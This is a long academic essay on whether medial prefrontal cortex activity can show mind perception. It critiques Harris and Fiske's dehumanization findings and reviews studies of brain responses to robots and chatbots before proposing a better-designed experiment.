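In *Is the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Necessary for Theory of Mind?*, Otti, Wohlschlaeger and Noll-Hussong (2015) showed 20 people short animations of two triangles. In some, the triangles moved as if they were coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising each other, and in others they moved at random. When participants described the animations afterward, they attributed more intention to the triangles in the first kind (14.1 against 3.9 on a 20-point scale). Areas toward the back and side of the brain were more active during these animations than during the random ones, but the mPFC was not, even at a lenient statistical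 threshold.

The researchers found no significant response in the mPFC. They also calculated how well the data fit two hypotheses, one that the mPFC did not respond and the other that it responded as strongly as an active area in the temporal lobe. The data favored no response by a factor of four to six, depending on the part of the mPFC. This makes a strong response unlikely but does not rule out a weak one. Participants described the animations on a second viewing after the scan, so they may have seen less intention in them the first time.

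Brain damage provides a more direct test of whether people need the mPFC to mentalize. Otti and colleagues cite a patient with extensive frontal lobe damage who could still reason about other people's mental states. One patient is not enough to generalize from, and Jenkins and colleagues refer to other studies in which mPFC damage did affect this ability.

Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, tested an unusually large group, including 33 people with mPFC damage, 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 without brain damage. Participants had to learn from feedback whether each of two strangers would prefer a smaller reward now or a larger one later. The strangers were computer simulations, but participants believed they were real people.

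People with mPFC damage predicted the strangers' choices correctly about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did slightly worse than people without brain damage, who averaged 81 and 85 percent for the two strangers, but no differently from people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The mPFC is therefore not necessary for learning what other people prefer. But someone could do well by noticing that a stranger usually takes the money now, without considering what the stranger thinks or feels, so the result is weaker evidence about whether mentalizing requires the mPFC.

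Damage to the upper mPFC was associated with being more easily influenced by the impulsive stranger, while damage to the lower mPFC was associated with a stronger preference for immediate rewards in participants' own choices. The latter finding fits the imaging evidence that connects the lower mPFC with value.

These studies support the claim that the mPFC contributes to social thinking, but not that it is necessary. They do not show how often a healthy brain mentalizes without the region, because patients may have learned to compensate for the damage. Harris and Fiske need the region to be necessary if a weak signal is to rule out thoughts about a mind. They mainly cite scans as evidence for this, but scans show that the region is active during a task, not that the task requires it.

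### Other explanations for the weaker response

The students may have thought about homeless people's minds but found those minds unlike their own. Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji, who ran the 2005 experiment on impressions of people and objects, tested the effect of similarity in *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others* (2006). Fifteen people read about two strangers, one liberal and one conservative. In the scanner, they guessed each stranger's opinions and preferences, such as whether the stranger looked forward to going home for Thanksgiving. A reaction-time test then measured which stranger each participant identified with more.

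The upper mPFC was more active for the dissimilar stranger. The lower mPFC was more active for the similar one, with its signal rising by 0.18 percent for the similar stranger and falling by 0.11 percent for the dissimilar one. The researchers measured these responses in voxels they had selected for showing a difference, which probably exaggerates the gap. Still, participants were guessing both strangers' opinions, so they were mentalizing about the dissimilar stranger even while activity in the lower mPFC was low.

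Princeton students may well identify more with business professionals than with homeless people, and Harris and Fiske did not report asking them whether they did. This explanation fits the later finding by Bruneau and colleagues that activity in the lower mPFC varied with ratings of similarity. It also fits the stronger upper mPFC response to an alcoholic in Dricu and colleagues' study.

Similarity remains a plausible but unestablished explanation, and other evidence counts against it. In their 2011 scan, Harris and Fiske collected similarity ratings and found no mPFC area where activity tracked them. They also cite earlier work in which White participants had significant mPFC activity while judging the age of Black faces, so belonging to a different group does not by itself remove the response. The peak that Mitchell and colleagues found in the lower mPFC is also about 2.5 centimeters from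 the 2006 peaks.

The lower mPFC might instead have responded to how much students valued what they saw. The strong response to rich people and professionals suggests that simple liking fits the results poorly. Social status fits them better, and *Dissociable impacts of perceived race and ascribed status in event-related brain potentials* (2026) cites several studies in which lower mPFC activity was sensitive to what people knew about others' status.

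Value could also explain why a stack of money and a sports car were the only objects that activated the mPFC. But a space shuttle and a statue of a tiger, Princeton's mascot, evoked pride without activating it, although one might expect students to value those too. The object study used too few pictures to settle the question.

Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation. *An attachment theoretical perspective for the neural representation of close others* describes a 2010 experiment by Krienen, Tu and Buckner in which people judged the preferences of friends and strangers. Several regions, including the mPFC, were more active for friends. But everyone in the 2006 photographs was presumably a stranger, and few students know Olympic athletes personally. The students might have been less familiar with homeless people as a group, as those in the 2011 study were. In that study, however, familiarity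 was related to activity in the superior temporal sulcus but not in the mPFC, so unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation than similarity or value.

Students may also have looked away from the unpleasant pictures. They had time to glance at a man's face and then look at the pavement, and Harris and Fiske report no record of eye movements. The students chose disgust far more often than chance, so they must have seen the photographs well enough to feel something, but a glance could have been enough for that.

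Looking away might be part of how people avoid thinking about someone's mind, as when a commuter avoids a homeless man's eyes. In that case, it would explain dehumanized perception rather than be an alternative explanation for the weaker mPFC response. But people also look away from a wound, even when they are worried about the injured person. Eye tracking could show whether the mPFC response is still weaker on trials where participants looked at the faces for equally long.

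Finally, students' minds may have wandered while they looked at the cross, which would have lowered the measured response to every kind of photograph equally. An equal drop could explain why the response to disgust pictures fell below the threshold, but not why it was the weakest.

A delayed thought could have a similar effect. If a student began to wonder about a homeless man only after the cross appeared, the resulting brain activity would have raised the baseline instead of the response to the man's photograph, so it would have been counted as rest.

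### How far the defenses of reverse inference help

Poldrack considers reverse inference useful for finding new hypotheses and thinks researchers can measure and improve the strength of such inferences. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, a 2013 blog post, he objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy," which had begun to appear in peer reviews.

Poldrack was responding to *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (Hutzler, 2014), which had just appeared online. Hutzler proposed calculating a region's selectivity within a particular task instead of across all tasks, because a region that responds to many things in general may respond to only one of them within a single task. Poldrack accepted the analysis but replied that researchers rarely have earlier data from nearly the same task. They mostly use reverse inference when they don't know what to expect.

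This limits how much the proposal can help Harris and Fiske. To use it, they would need earlier scans of people choosing the emotion that a photograph evoked, along with separate evidence of whether those people were thinking about minds. The studies they cite lack this evidence because all of them required social judgments. Their 2007 experiment comes closer, because mPFC activity rose when participants guessed food preferences instead of ages. That shows the region is sensitive to a mentalizing question about photographs, but it does not show that people are not mentalizing when the region responds weakly to a different question.

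Calzavarini and Cevolani summarize another defense, by the philosopher Edouard Machery. He suggests comparing how probable the scan would be under each of two hypotheses, without having to choose a prior. For the 2006 finding, the hypotheses might be that students ignored homeless people's minds, or that they considered those minds but found them dissimilar.

Both hypotheses, that students ignored a person's mind and that they considered it but found it dissimilar to their own, predict weak activity in the lower mPFC. If, to take invented numbers, weak activity would occur 60 percent of the time under the first hypothesis and 50 percent under the second, observing it favors the first by a ratio of only 1.2. The upper mPFC would be more informative because it should be relatively active if students were considering a dissimilar mind. Suppose that weak activity in both parts would occur 45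 percent of the time under the first hypothesis and 15 percent under the second. Observing weak activity in both would then favor the first by a ratio of 3. Machery's method thus identifies a measurement that would strengthen the published result, although the method alone does not strengthen it.

Decoding is a more ambitious approach that uses the pattern of activity across many voxels instead of its overall strength. Researchers train a program on brain scans labeled with the task each person was doing, then test whether it can identify the task from new scans. According to *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, an ordinary comparison shows that a task activates an area, but not that the activity is specific to one mental process, so researchers hope that decoding can provide a better basis for reverse inference.

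The 2025 study of the mPFC shows that patterns of activity can carry information that average activity does not. Levorsen and colleagues found no difference in the strength of the mPFC response to their four tasks, yet a program could distinguish the patterns. It separated judgments about oneself from judgments about a friend with 63 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. The patterns also overlapped considerably. Together, the patterns for the friend, feelings and memories accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the self pattern that could be explained given the noise in the data.

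To apply this to dehumanization, researchers could train a program to recognize mentalizing in tasks that require it, then test it on people looking at photographs of homeless people without instructions. None of the follow-up studies of low-low groups described earlier did this. The program would also have to work outside the tasks it was trained on. In 2017, *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reported little evidence that such programs generalize to new laboratories, experimental designs and groups of people.

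Decoding also remains a kind of reverse inference. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) points out that it is unreliable when the same pattern can accompany more than one mental state. A program trained on scans of people guessing a friend's personality might detect affection for the friend and miss wary thoughts about a stranger. Decoding could eventually do more for this case than the other statistical defenses, but it does not yet support the 2006 conclusion.

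The remaining defense of this inference is that several kinds of evidence support it. The tasks that Harris and Fiske cite are good evidence that social thinking often activates the mPFC. But because all the tasks are social, they cannot show that other kinds of thinking don't activate it too. Some of the tasks also involve thinking about oneself, which students could do while looking at anyone.

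Harris and Fiske also mention that the disgust pictures evoked activity in the amygdala and insula. Inferring disgust from this activity is itself a reverse inference, and the students had already reported disgust by pressing a button. Even if the inference is correct, it does not show that the students ignored anyone's mind.

Behavioral evidence is more useful. Poldrack recommends using it to raise the prior, and cites a study of moral dilemmas in which response times supported an inference about emotion from brain activity. For dehumanized perception, the best behavioral evidence is that students used fewer mental-state verbs to describe people stereotyped as low in both warmth and competence.

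Suppose this finding about verbs raises someone's estimate that people overlook such minds from 50 to 70 percent. A null result from the small study in the invented example would then raise it only to 76 percent. One group of students wrote the descriptions and another viewed the photographs in the scanner, so it is unclear whether the two measures reflect the same thing. Researchers could find out by collecting both measures from the same people and testing whether those with the weakest mPFC response to a homeless person also use the fewest mental-state verbs to describe that person's day.

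## Brain responses to robots and chatbots, and what they can show

Most brain imaging studies that include machines were designed to study responses to people. A computer can play a game or answer a question, so researchers used it as a comparison condition that resembled a social encounter without another person. The same scans also show how the brain responds to machines, and researchers have recently begun to study responses to chatbots as a topic in itself.

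### Games against people, robots and computers

In 2002 Gallagher and colleagues scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors. According to the review *The role of social cognition in decision making*, the mPFC was more active when participants believed they were playing a person than when they believed they were playing a computer that followed simple, fixed rules. The review also describes an experiment with other games in which the supposed person and the computer made identical moves, so only the participants' beliefs could explain the difference.

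In *Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008), 20 men met four opponents before a brain scan: a laptop, a pair of robotic Lego arms that pressed buttons, a child-sized robot called BARTHOC Jr. with a moving face and hands, and a man. During the scan, they played each opponent at a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. All four opponents made random moves, but every participant believed the games were real.

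The researchers numbered the opponents from 1 for the laptop to 4 for the man and looked for areas where activity rose with the number. They found two, the right temporoparietal junction (t = 6.83) and the upper mPFC (t = 4.49). Compared with a task that had no opponent, BARTHOC Jr. and the man clearly activated the mPFC, while the laptop and the Lego arms did so only at a more lenient threshold. As in the 2006 study of social groups, whether a response counted as present depended partly on the threshold.

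Krach and colleagues concluded that the more human a machine seems, the more readily people build a model of its mind. But participants also had more fun with the more humanlike opponents, and *Brain bases of real time social interaction* notes that human partners activate the brain's reward regions while computer partners do not. Part of the effect may therefore reflect motivation. BARTHOC Jr. also turned toward whoever was playing during the briefing, which the Lego arms could not do. Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues argue in *Beyond human-likeness* that people attribute mental states to a robot more because it seems social than because it seems human.

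The game also gave participants a reason to predict their opponents. By the published payoffs, a player who cooperated earned 20 points if the opponent cooperated and 10 if the opponent defected, while a player who defected earned 20 or 0. Cooperating therefore always earned at least as much as defecting, unlike in a true prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns more. But participants were also instructed to win each series, and they could get ahead only by defecting when the opponent cooperated, so they had to guess the opponent's next move. The scans are therefore weak evidence about whether people think about a machine's mind when they have no reason to predict what it will do.

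The activity was also in a different location than in the 2006 study. The mPFC peak for human-likeness was about five centimeters above the area where Harris and Fiske found a weak response to homeless people and addicts.

Other studies have found the same general pattern. *Are women better mindreaders?* used the same kind of game with men and women and found a stronger mPFC response to a supposed person than to a computer, though the response also depended on the participant's gender. *Reduced engagement within social brain architecture* (2026), a meta-analysis of fMRI studies, reports less activity in social brain regions with artificial agents than with people. The meta-analysis combines the locations of reported peaks, so it can show where studies agree but not how large the difference is.

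### Objects with dispositions and robots on the Ascent scale

In *Brooms in Fantasia* (2008), Harris and Fiske studied anthropomorphism by scanning people as they read about objects behaving in ways that, in a person, would suggest a lasting disposition. They reported activity in the superior temporal sulcus but not in the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC). If participants attributed dispositions to the objects, they did so without a detectable response in the mPFC, the region Harris and Fiske use to measure mind perception.

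Bruneau and colleagues included robots among the ten targets in their study of dehumanization. On the 20-point Ascent scale, robots averaged 10.95, above puppies and rats but below every group of adult humans. According to the published table, participants also liked robots more than toddlers (13.78 against 10.21) and considered robots more similar to themselves (8.34 against 5.19). These results are odd enough to suggest that the rows for robots and toddlers may be switched. If so, correcting them would barely change the Ascent rating for robots, but it would mean that participants liked robots (10.21) about as much as homeless people (10.01).

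The study provides little evidence about brain responses to robots. The researchers included robots in the analysis that linked activity to ratings, but left them out of the comparisons between groups, which covered only people and animals. Robots' Ascent ratings are also hard to interpret, because a robot has no natural place on a scale from ape to human. A participant might choose the middle for lack of a better answer.

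### Conversations with robots

Conversation gives people a reason to consider what a partner means, even when they are not trying to win. In *Brain activity during reciprocal social interaction investigated using conversational robots*, 21 people held one-minute live conversations with a person and with a robot. The researchers expected the mPFC and the temporoparietal junction to be active only with the person. The temporoparietal junction was more active in the human conversations than in the robot ones, but the mPFC was not.

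A live person and a robot also talk differently, so the conversations differed in more than participants' beliefs about their partner. Comparing similar moments of conversation is one way to address this. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) used existing recordings from 25 people and separated sentences that referred to mental states from those that did not. *Domain‐specific and domain‐general neural network engagement during human–robot interactions* also reanalyzed a public set of conversations from 22 people. Such work can refine earlier results, but it cannot replace studies with new participants.

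Findings about robots may not apply to chatbots. *From robots to chatbots* points out that a text chatbot has no body, so researchers cannot use it to study brain systems that respond to movement and appearance. Any sense that a chatbot has a mind must come from its words or from what people believe about it.

### Conversations with chatbots

In *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) scanned 27 people as they read 16 written conversations. In half of them the respondent was a person, and in the other half it was Meena, a Google chatbot that predates ChatGPT. Participants could not tell the two apart. On average, they judged 4.7 of the 8 human respondents and 4.7 of the 8 chatbot respondents to be human.

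The researchers then trained a program to identify the respondent from patterns of brain activity. It was correct 69 percent of the time using the upper mPFC and 64 percent using the right temporoparietal junction, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For conversations that participants had judged to be human, accuracy fell to 56 and 57 percent but stayed above chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the brain registers differences people do not consciously notice.

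Activity patterns in the lower mPFC, about a centimeter from the area in the 2006 study, predicted with 60 percent accuracy whether the participant thought the respondent was a person, but did not predict whether it really was one. If this result holds up, activity there is more closely related to what people believe about a partner than to what the partner is.

With only eight conversations of each kind, however, the program could have relied on any consistent difference between the texts, such as sentence length or topic. Using the other three areas, it identified what participants believed with only about 40 percent accuracy, well below chance. Small, uneven sets of examples can produce such results, so the higher figures also warrant caution. Participants also knew they were looking for chatbots, so the results don't show what they would have thought without being asked.

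In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) used electrodes to record the brain activity of 59 Mandarin speakers as they read short exchanges. In one, somebody mentions eating fried chicken all day and receives the reply "You eat so healthily!", which is ironic if the writer meant the contradiction and a mistake if not. Both groups of participants read the same replies, but 30 people believed that a person had written them and 29 believed that an AI companion had.

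When participants later classified the replies, those who believed a human had written them called about 70 percent of the contradictory replies ironic and 15 percent misunderstandings. For replies attributed to an AI, the figures were about 55 and 39 percent. Ironic replies also increased two brain waves, but the increases were smaller when participants attributed the replies to the AI. The P200, which occurs about 200 milliseconds after the key word, increased by 0.21 microvolts for the AI and 0.50 for the human. The later P600 increased by 0.35 microvolts for the AI and 0.62 for the human.

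Rao and colleagues interpret the smaller P600 effect as a sign that people put less effort into working out what the AI meant. But the effect was also smaller in participants who considered AI more sincere and trustworthy, and the researchers suggest that trust made the irony easier for them to understand. A small P600 effect can thus mean either that someone tried less hard to find an intention or that they found it more easily. These explanations may both be right, but researchers cannot distinguish them from the P600 alone.

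The AI label also changes what people expect from language. In earlier work that Rao and colleagues summarize, participants had a larger P600 response to an AI's grammatical errors than to the same errors by a person, perhaps because they expected the AI to write correctly. In *A funny companion* (2025), jokes attributed to an AI produced a weaker response at first and a stronger one later. A difference between responses to people and to AI may therefore reflect surprise at the wording rather than thoughts about a mind.

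### Children and a storytelling chatbot

*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) studied children aged five and six as they made up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The children also told stories with a parent, and then with the parent and Fluffo together. The researchers used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to measure blood oxygenation near the brain's surface. Unlike fMRI, it lets a child sit up and talk.

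Afterward the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. They attributed more mental abilities to the parent, but often said that Fluffo could perceive and know things. Among the 18 of 23 children with usable recordings, those who attributed more perception to Fluffo had greater activity in the right upper mPFC when alone with it, and less when the parent joined in.

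These two findings may partly be the same finding. The baseline was each child's average activity across all three sessions, so a child whose activity was above that baseline when alone with Fluffo had to be below it, on average, in the other two sessions. The sample of 18 children was also small. A study of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about .6 or higher.

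Fluffo had speech recognition and responded to what the children said, so a child who said it could hear may have been describing it reasonably rather than anthropomorphizing it. The result would be more relevant to mind perception if mPFC activity had varied with the children's beliefs about Fluffo's feelings.

### One language model under two labels

In *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, Rachel Metzgar, a doctoral student at Princeton, describes a study whose design avoids many of these problems. In the study, 23 people each had 40 spoken conversations in an fMRI scanner. They thought that some of their partners were people and others were AI systems such as ChatGPT, but every partner was the same language model with the same instructions.

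Metzgar's *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds?* gives early results from 15 participants. They rated conversations with supposed people as better (3.04 against 2.82) and felt more connected to those partners (2.72 against 2.40). Some said this was because the supposed people seemed more natural, or because they could almost feel those partners pausing to think. All 15 said that current chatbots have no mind and are not conscious.

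Yet in the full sample, participants used more mental-state language overall with the partners they thought were AI (p = .035), although they tended to use more words about thinking with those they thought were human (p = .058). The overall difference probably reflects the several uses of such language. For example, "Do you think I should go?" can be a polite way to ask for advice. The reasoning behind Harris and Fiske's 2011 count of mental-state verbs would instead imply that Metzgar's participants considered the minds of chatbots more than those of people, even though they denied that chatbots have minds. Metzgar's study is still in preparation, and its full brain results are not yet published.

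Labels also affect how close people feel to a conversation partner. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026), a news report, describes a study in which AI created more closeness than human partners did in deep conversations, provided participants thought it was a person. They felt less close to it when they knew it was a machine.

### Where people place AI on warmth and competence

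If low warmth and low competence reduce the mPFC response to human groups, they might do the same for machines. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) studied 3,300 participants and found that both qualities are prominent in people's impressions of AI systems. A system seemed warmer when its goals matched human interests, and more competent when it operated without human direction. Participants were more willing to cooperate with a system they considered warm and competent.

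The result for warmth matches the stereotype content model. Perceived competence must come from something other than social status, because AI systems do not have jobs or money of their own.

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, had 529 people rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. They rated ChatGPT's capacity to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults. They rated its capacity to feel, called experience, below that of everything except robots. Reading a news story that described language models in human or computational terms did not change the ratings.

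People can consider a machine helpful without thinking that it feels anything, so a low rating for experience does not mean low warmth. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare written replies to personal stories. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But people may find a reply compassionate without seeing its author as warm. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that many would still rather hear from a person.

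None of these studies identifies an AI system that people see the way they see homeless people and addicts. Chatbots seem too capable for the low-warmth, low-competence quadrant, and their replies often seem kind. In other experiments, people have tended to rate artificial partners as less competent and less likable than human ones, but those ratings were not necessarily low. Harris and Fiske also chose their photographs because they evoked disgust, and these studies provide no evidence that AI systems evoke it.

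A machine could still seem low in both warmth and competence. An insurance chatbot that misunderstands every question and seems designed to reject claims would appear incompetent and opposed to the customer's interests. But customers would probably feel anger rather than disgust, so even this chatbot might not closely match the groups in the 2006 study.

### Three questions about a machine's mind

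Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a condolence letter. A scan of her brain might seem relevant to three questions, which have different answers.

One question is whether she thinks about the chatbot's mind without being asked to, which is called spontaneous mind perception. She might wonder whether it finds her draft too cold, or she might just copy its suggestions. This is the only one of the three questions that mPFC activity could address directly, though the region also responds to things other than thinking about minds.

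Another question is whether she believes the chatbot has a mind, and asking her is a better way to find out than scanning her. She could wonder what it "wants" her to say while being certain that it wants nothing, as Metzgar's participants may have done. She could also believe it has some kind of mind but be too upset about her friend's death to think about that mind.

*A Process Account of Dehumanization* applies its two-phase account of mind perception to anthropomorphism. On this account, people must recognize that a thing might have a mind before they attribute more or less of one to it. But people may also use the idea of a mind as a convenient way to predict a machine, without first recognizing that it might have one. For example, someone can say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without believing that it has a mind.

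Whether the chatbot actually has a mind is a question about the chatbot, not about her. If two chatbots looked and behaved exactly alike but only one had a mind, her brain would receive the same information from both. Her response would therefore be equally likely in either case:

P(response | mind) / P(response | no mind) = 1

By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change anyone's estimate. The experiments illustrate the same point. Participants responded differently to Krach's four opponents depending on what they saw and believed, even though all four opponents made random moves.

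To use brain scans to detect machine minds, researchers would first have to test the scans on machines known to have minds and on others known to have none. They would therefore need another way to tell which machines have minds, which would make the scans unnecessary. A machine with a mind might still behave in subtly different ways, and a perceiver's brain might detect this before the perceiver does. The findings of Wei and colleagues make this seem more plausible, but their program distinguished texts by people from texts by a chatbot, which differ in style whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

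### What a weak response could mean

If the woman's mPFC shows little activity while she uses the chatbot, she may have already decided that chatbots do not have minds and stopped thinking about the question. If she is right, the weak response reflects a correct judgment that she has no need to keep revisiting.

She may also never have considered the question. Her response could be just as weak, and if chatbots have no minds, her behavior would be just as appropriate, but she would be right by luck. If a future chatbot had a mind, she would overlook it, whereas someone who had thought about the question might notice a reason to reconsider.

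Or she may have thought about the chatbot's mind without the scanner detecting it in the mPFC. This may have happened when Otti and colleagues scanned people watching animated triangles. In Krach's study, the laptop's effect on the mPFC appeared only at a lenient threshold.

### What a strong response could mean

A strong response is also hard to interpret. People often predict what a machine will do by treating it as if it had goals, because this works. A chess player who asks what the computer is planning can choose a better move without believing that it plans anything. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* identified a brain network whose activity during strategic games follows people's changing beliefs about how sophisticated their opponent is. According to Neuroscience News' *How Your Brain Sizes Up Others in Real-Time*, this network was active when people played against either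 human or AI opponents. Such activity may show that someone is reasoning carefully about an opponent's strategy, whatever they think the opponent is.

Pretence could have the same effect. Fluffo introduced itself as a red panda that lived in nearby mountains, and the children's task was to invent a story with it. A child who imagined what Fluffo felt may have been playing along. Adults similarly worry about characters in films without believing that they exist.

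A person can be attracted to an artificial character while knowing that it is artificial. PsyPost's *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings* describes a study in which a responsive AI companion increased activity in brain regions associated with social understanding, and reports that the activity resembled that of romantic love. But each of those regions is involved in more than one mental process, so the activity does not establish that participants regarded the companion as human.

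People interacting with a robot or chatbot may also be thinking about human minds. A user who receives a strange answer might wonder why the company designed the chatbot that way, or suspect that an employee is typing. The mPFC could respond to these thoughts, and the experimenter could wrongly attribute the activity to thoughts about the machine.

A strong response also does not show that participants thought about minds spontaneously. Van Overwalle and Vandekerckhove (2013), in *Implicit and explicit social mentalizing*, report that the mPFC and the temporoparietal junction are active both when people infer mental states automatically and when they are instructed to. Researchers cannot tell from the scan which of these happened, so they have to design the experiment to avoid prompting participants to think about minds.

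### Why machines differ from despised human groups

Describing a weak response to a chatbot as the machine equivalent of dehumanized perception would assume that the chatbot has a mind. Harris and Fiske's interpretation also depends on an assumption about minds, but they could take for granted that homeless people and addicts have them. If a student really failed to consider a homeless man's thoughts and feelings, the student missed something that was there. Recognizing this as a mistake requires knowledge about the man that the scan does not provide.

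We do not know whether machines have minds, so the same lack of thought about a mind could be either an omission or an appropriate response.

| | The target has a mind | The target has no mind |
|---|---|---|
| The perceiver considers a mind | Recognition | Overattribution, unless it is a strategy or pretence |
| The perceiver does not consider a mind | Overlooking | Appropriate |

Every human target in the 2006 study has a mind, and the triangles in Otti's study do not. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems have minds, so they cannot use brain activity to tell which perceivers are mistaken about them.

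A weaker brain response to a chatbot than to a person may simply reflect participants' belief that only the person has a mind. A weaker response to a homeless man than to a businessman can't be justified that way, because both men have minds. Comparing two machines would be more informative than comparing a machine with a person. If people thought less about the mind of an unfriendly chatbot than about that of a friendly one, and both ran on the same model, a real difference in their minds would be an unlikely explanation.

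Machines also have an advantage for testing the 2006 hypothesis, because researchers can give a chatbot any combination of warmth and competence without changing its name, voice or appearance. Making a homeless man seem warm and competent would change much else about him and his photograph. Experiments with chatbots could show whether those two impressions affect the mPFC by themselves, but not whether they explain the weak response to homeless people, which disgust, unfamiliarity and guilt may also influence.

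### A more informative study

A better experiment would build on Metzgar's design. Participants would work on a quiz with a series of unseen partners, believing that some were people and others were machines. The same language model would write every partner's messages, so supposed people and machines would behave alike. The messages should avoid personal stories, because one of Metzgar's participants found it strange when supposed chatbots described their own experiences.

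Half of the partners would share a prize with the participant and half would compete for it, which should change how warm they seem. Half would usually give correct answers, and half would often be wrong. Before the scans, a separate group would rate how warm, competent, disgusting, enjoyable and surprising the partners were. Without these ratings, researchers could not tell whether a partner seemed low in both warmth and competence or was merely annoying.

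Nobody would mention minds during the quiz. Afterward, participants would describe each partner in their own words, and coders would count all references to mental states, including adjectives such as "lonely," which Harris and Fiske left out because they counted only verbs. Last, participants would report whether they thought each partner could think or feel, how sure they were, and whether they had doubted that it was a person or a machine.

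Participants would also do a separate mentalizing task in the scanner, reading stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Both kinds of story require keeping track of something that is no longer true, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind. The difference in activity between the two would locate the relevant part of the mPFC in each participant, using data independent of the quiz. It would also show whether the scanner could detect that participant's mentalizing.

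| Response to a machine partner | Response in the mentalizing task | What the participant says | Most plausible interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Clear | It has no mind | The participant treated it as mindless |
| Weak | Clear | It may have a mind | The participant did not consider its mind unprompted |
| Weak | Weak | Anything | The measure was not sensitive enough |
| Strong | Clear | It has no mind | Strategy, pretence or thoughts about its designers |
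| Strong | Clear | It has a mind | Spontaneous mind perception |

These interpretations would still be only probable, because the mPFC also responds to other things. The written descriptions would help interpret the scans. For example, a participant who had a weak response but described a partner as "desperate to win" had evidently thought about its mind, at least by the time of writing.

The researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting data, as Kim and colleagues did and Rao and colleagues did not. The plan would name the brain region, the rules for excluding participants who saw through the deception, and the main comparison. Since the weakest evidence from 2006 concerns the difference between despised and pitied groups, the main comparison should involve partners who are incompetent but differ in warmth:

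D = (human, warm − human, cold) − (machine, warm − machine, cold)

Each term is the average mPFC response to that kind of incompetent partner. A positive D would mean that coldness reduces the response to partners believed to be human more than it reduces the response to machines. If D is close to zero and both differences in parentheses are positive, coldness reduces both responses about equally, and the effect does not depend on believing that the partner is human.

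Such a comparison needs a large sample because D combines four noisy measurements instead of two. If all four vary equally and are equally correlated, the standard deviation of D is √2 times that of a single difference in parentheses. If warmth has an effect of d = 0.4 for supposed people and none for machines, detecting the effect for people with 80 percent power would take about 50 participants, and detecting D would take about 100. If the effect for machines were half as large as for people, detecting D would take about 400.

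The plan should also state how small a difference must be to count as negligible, so that a null result could be informative. If D were zero, a study of 100 people would have about an 80 percent chance of showing that it was smaller than d = 0.3 in either direction. A study of ten people, the number in the 2006 study, would have almost no chance.
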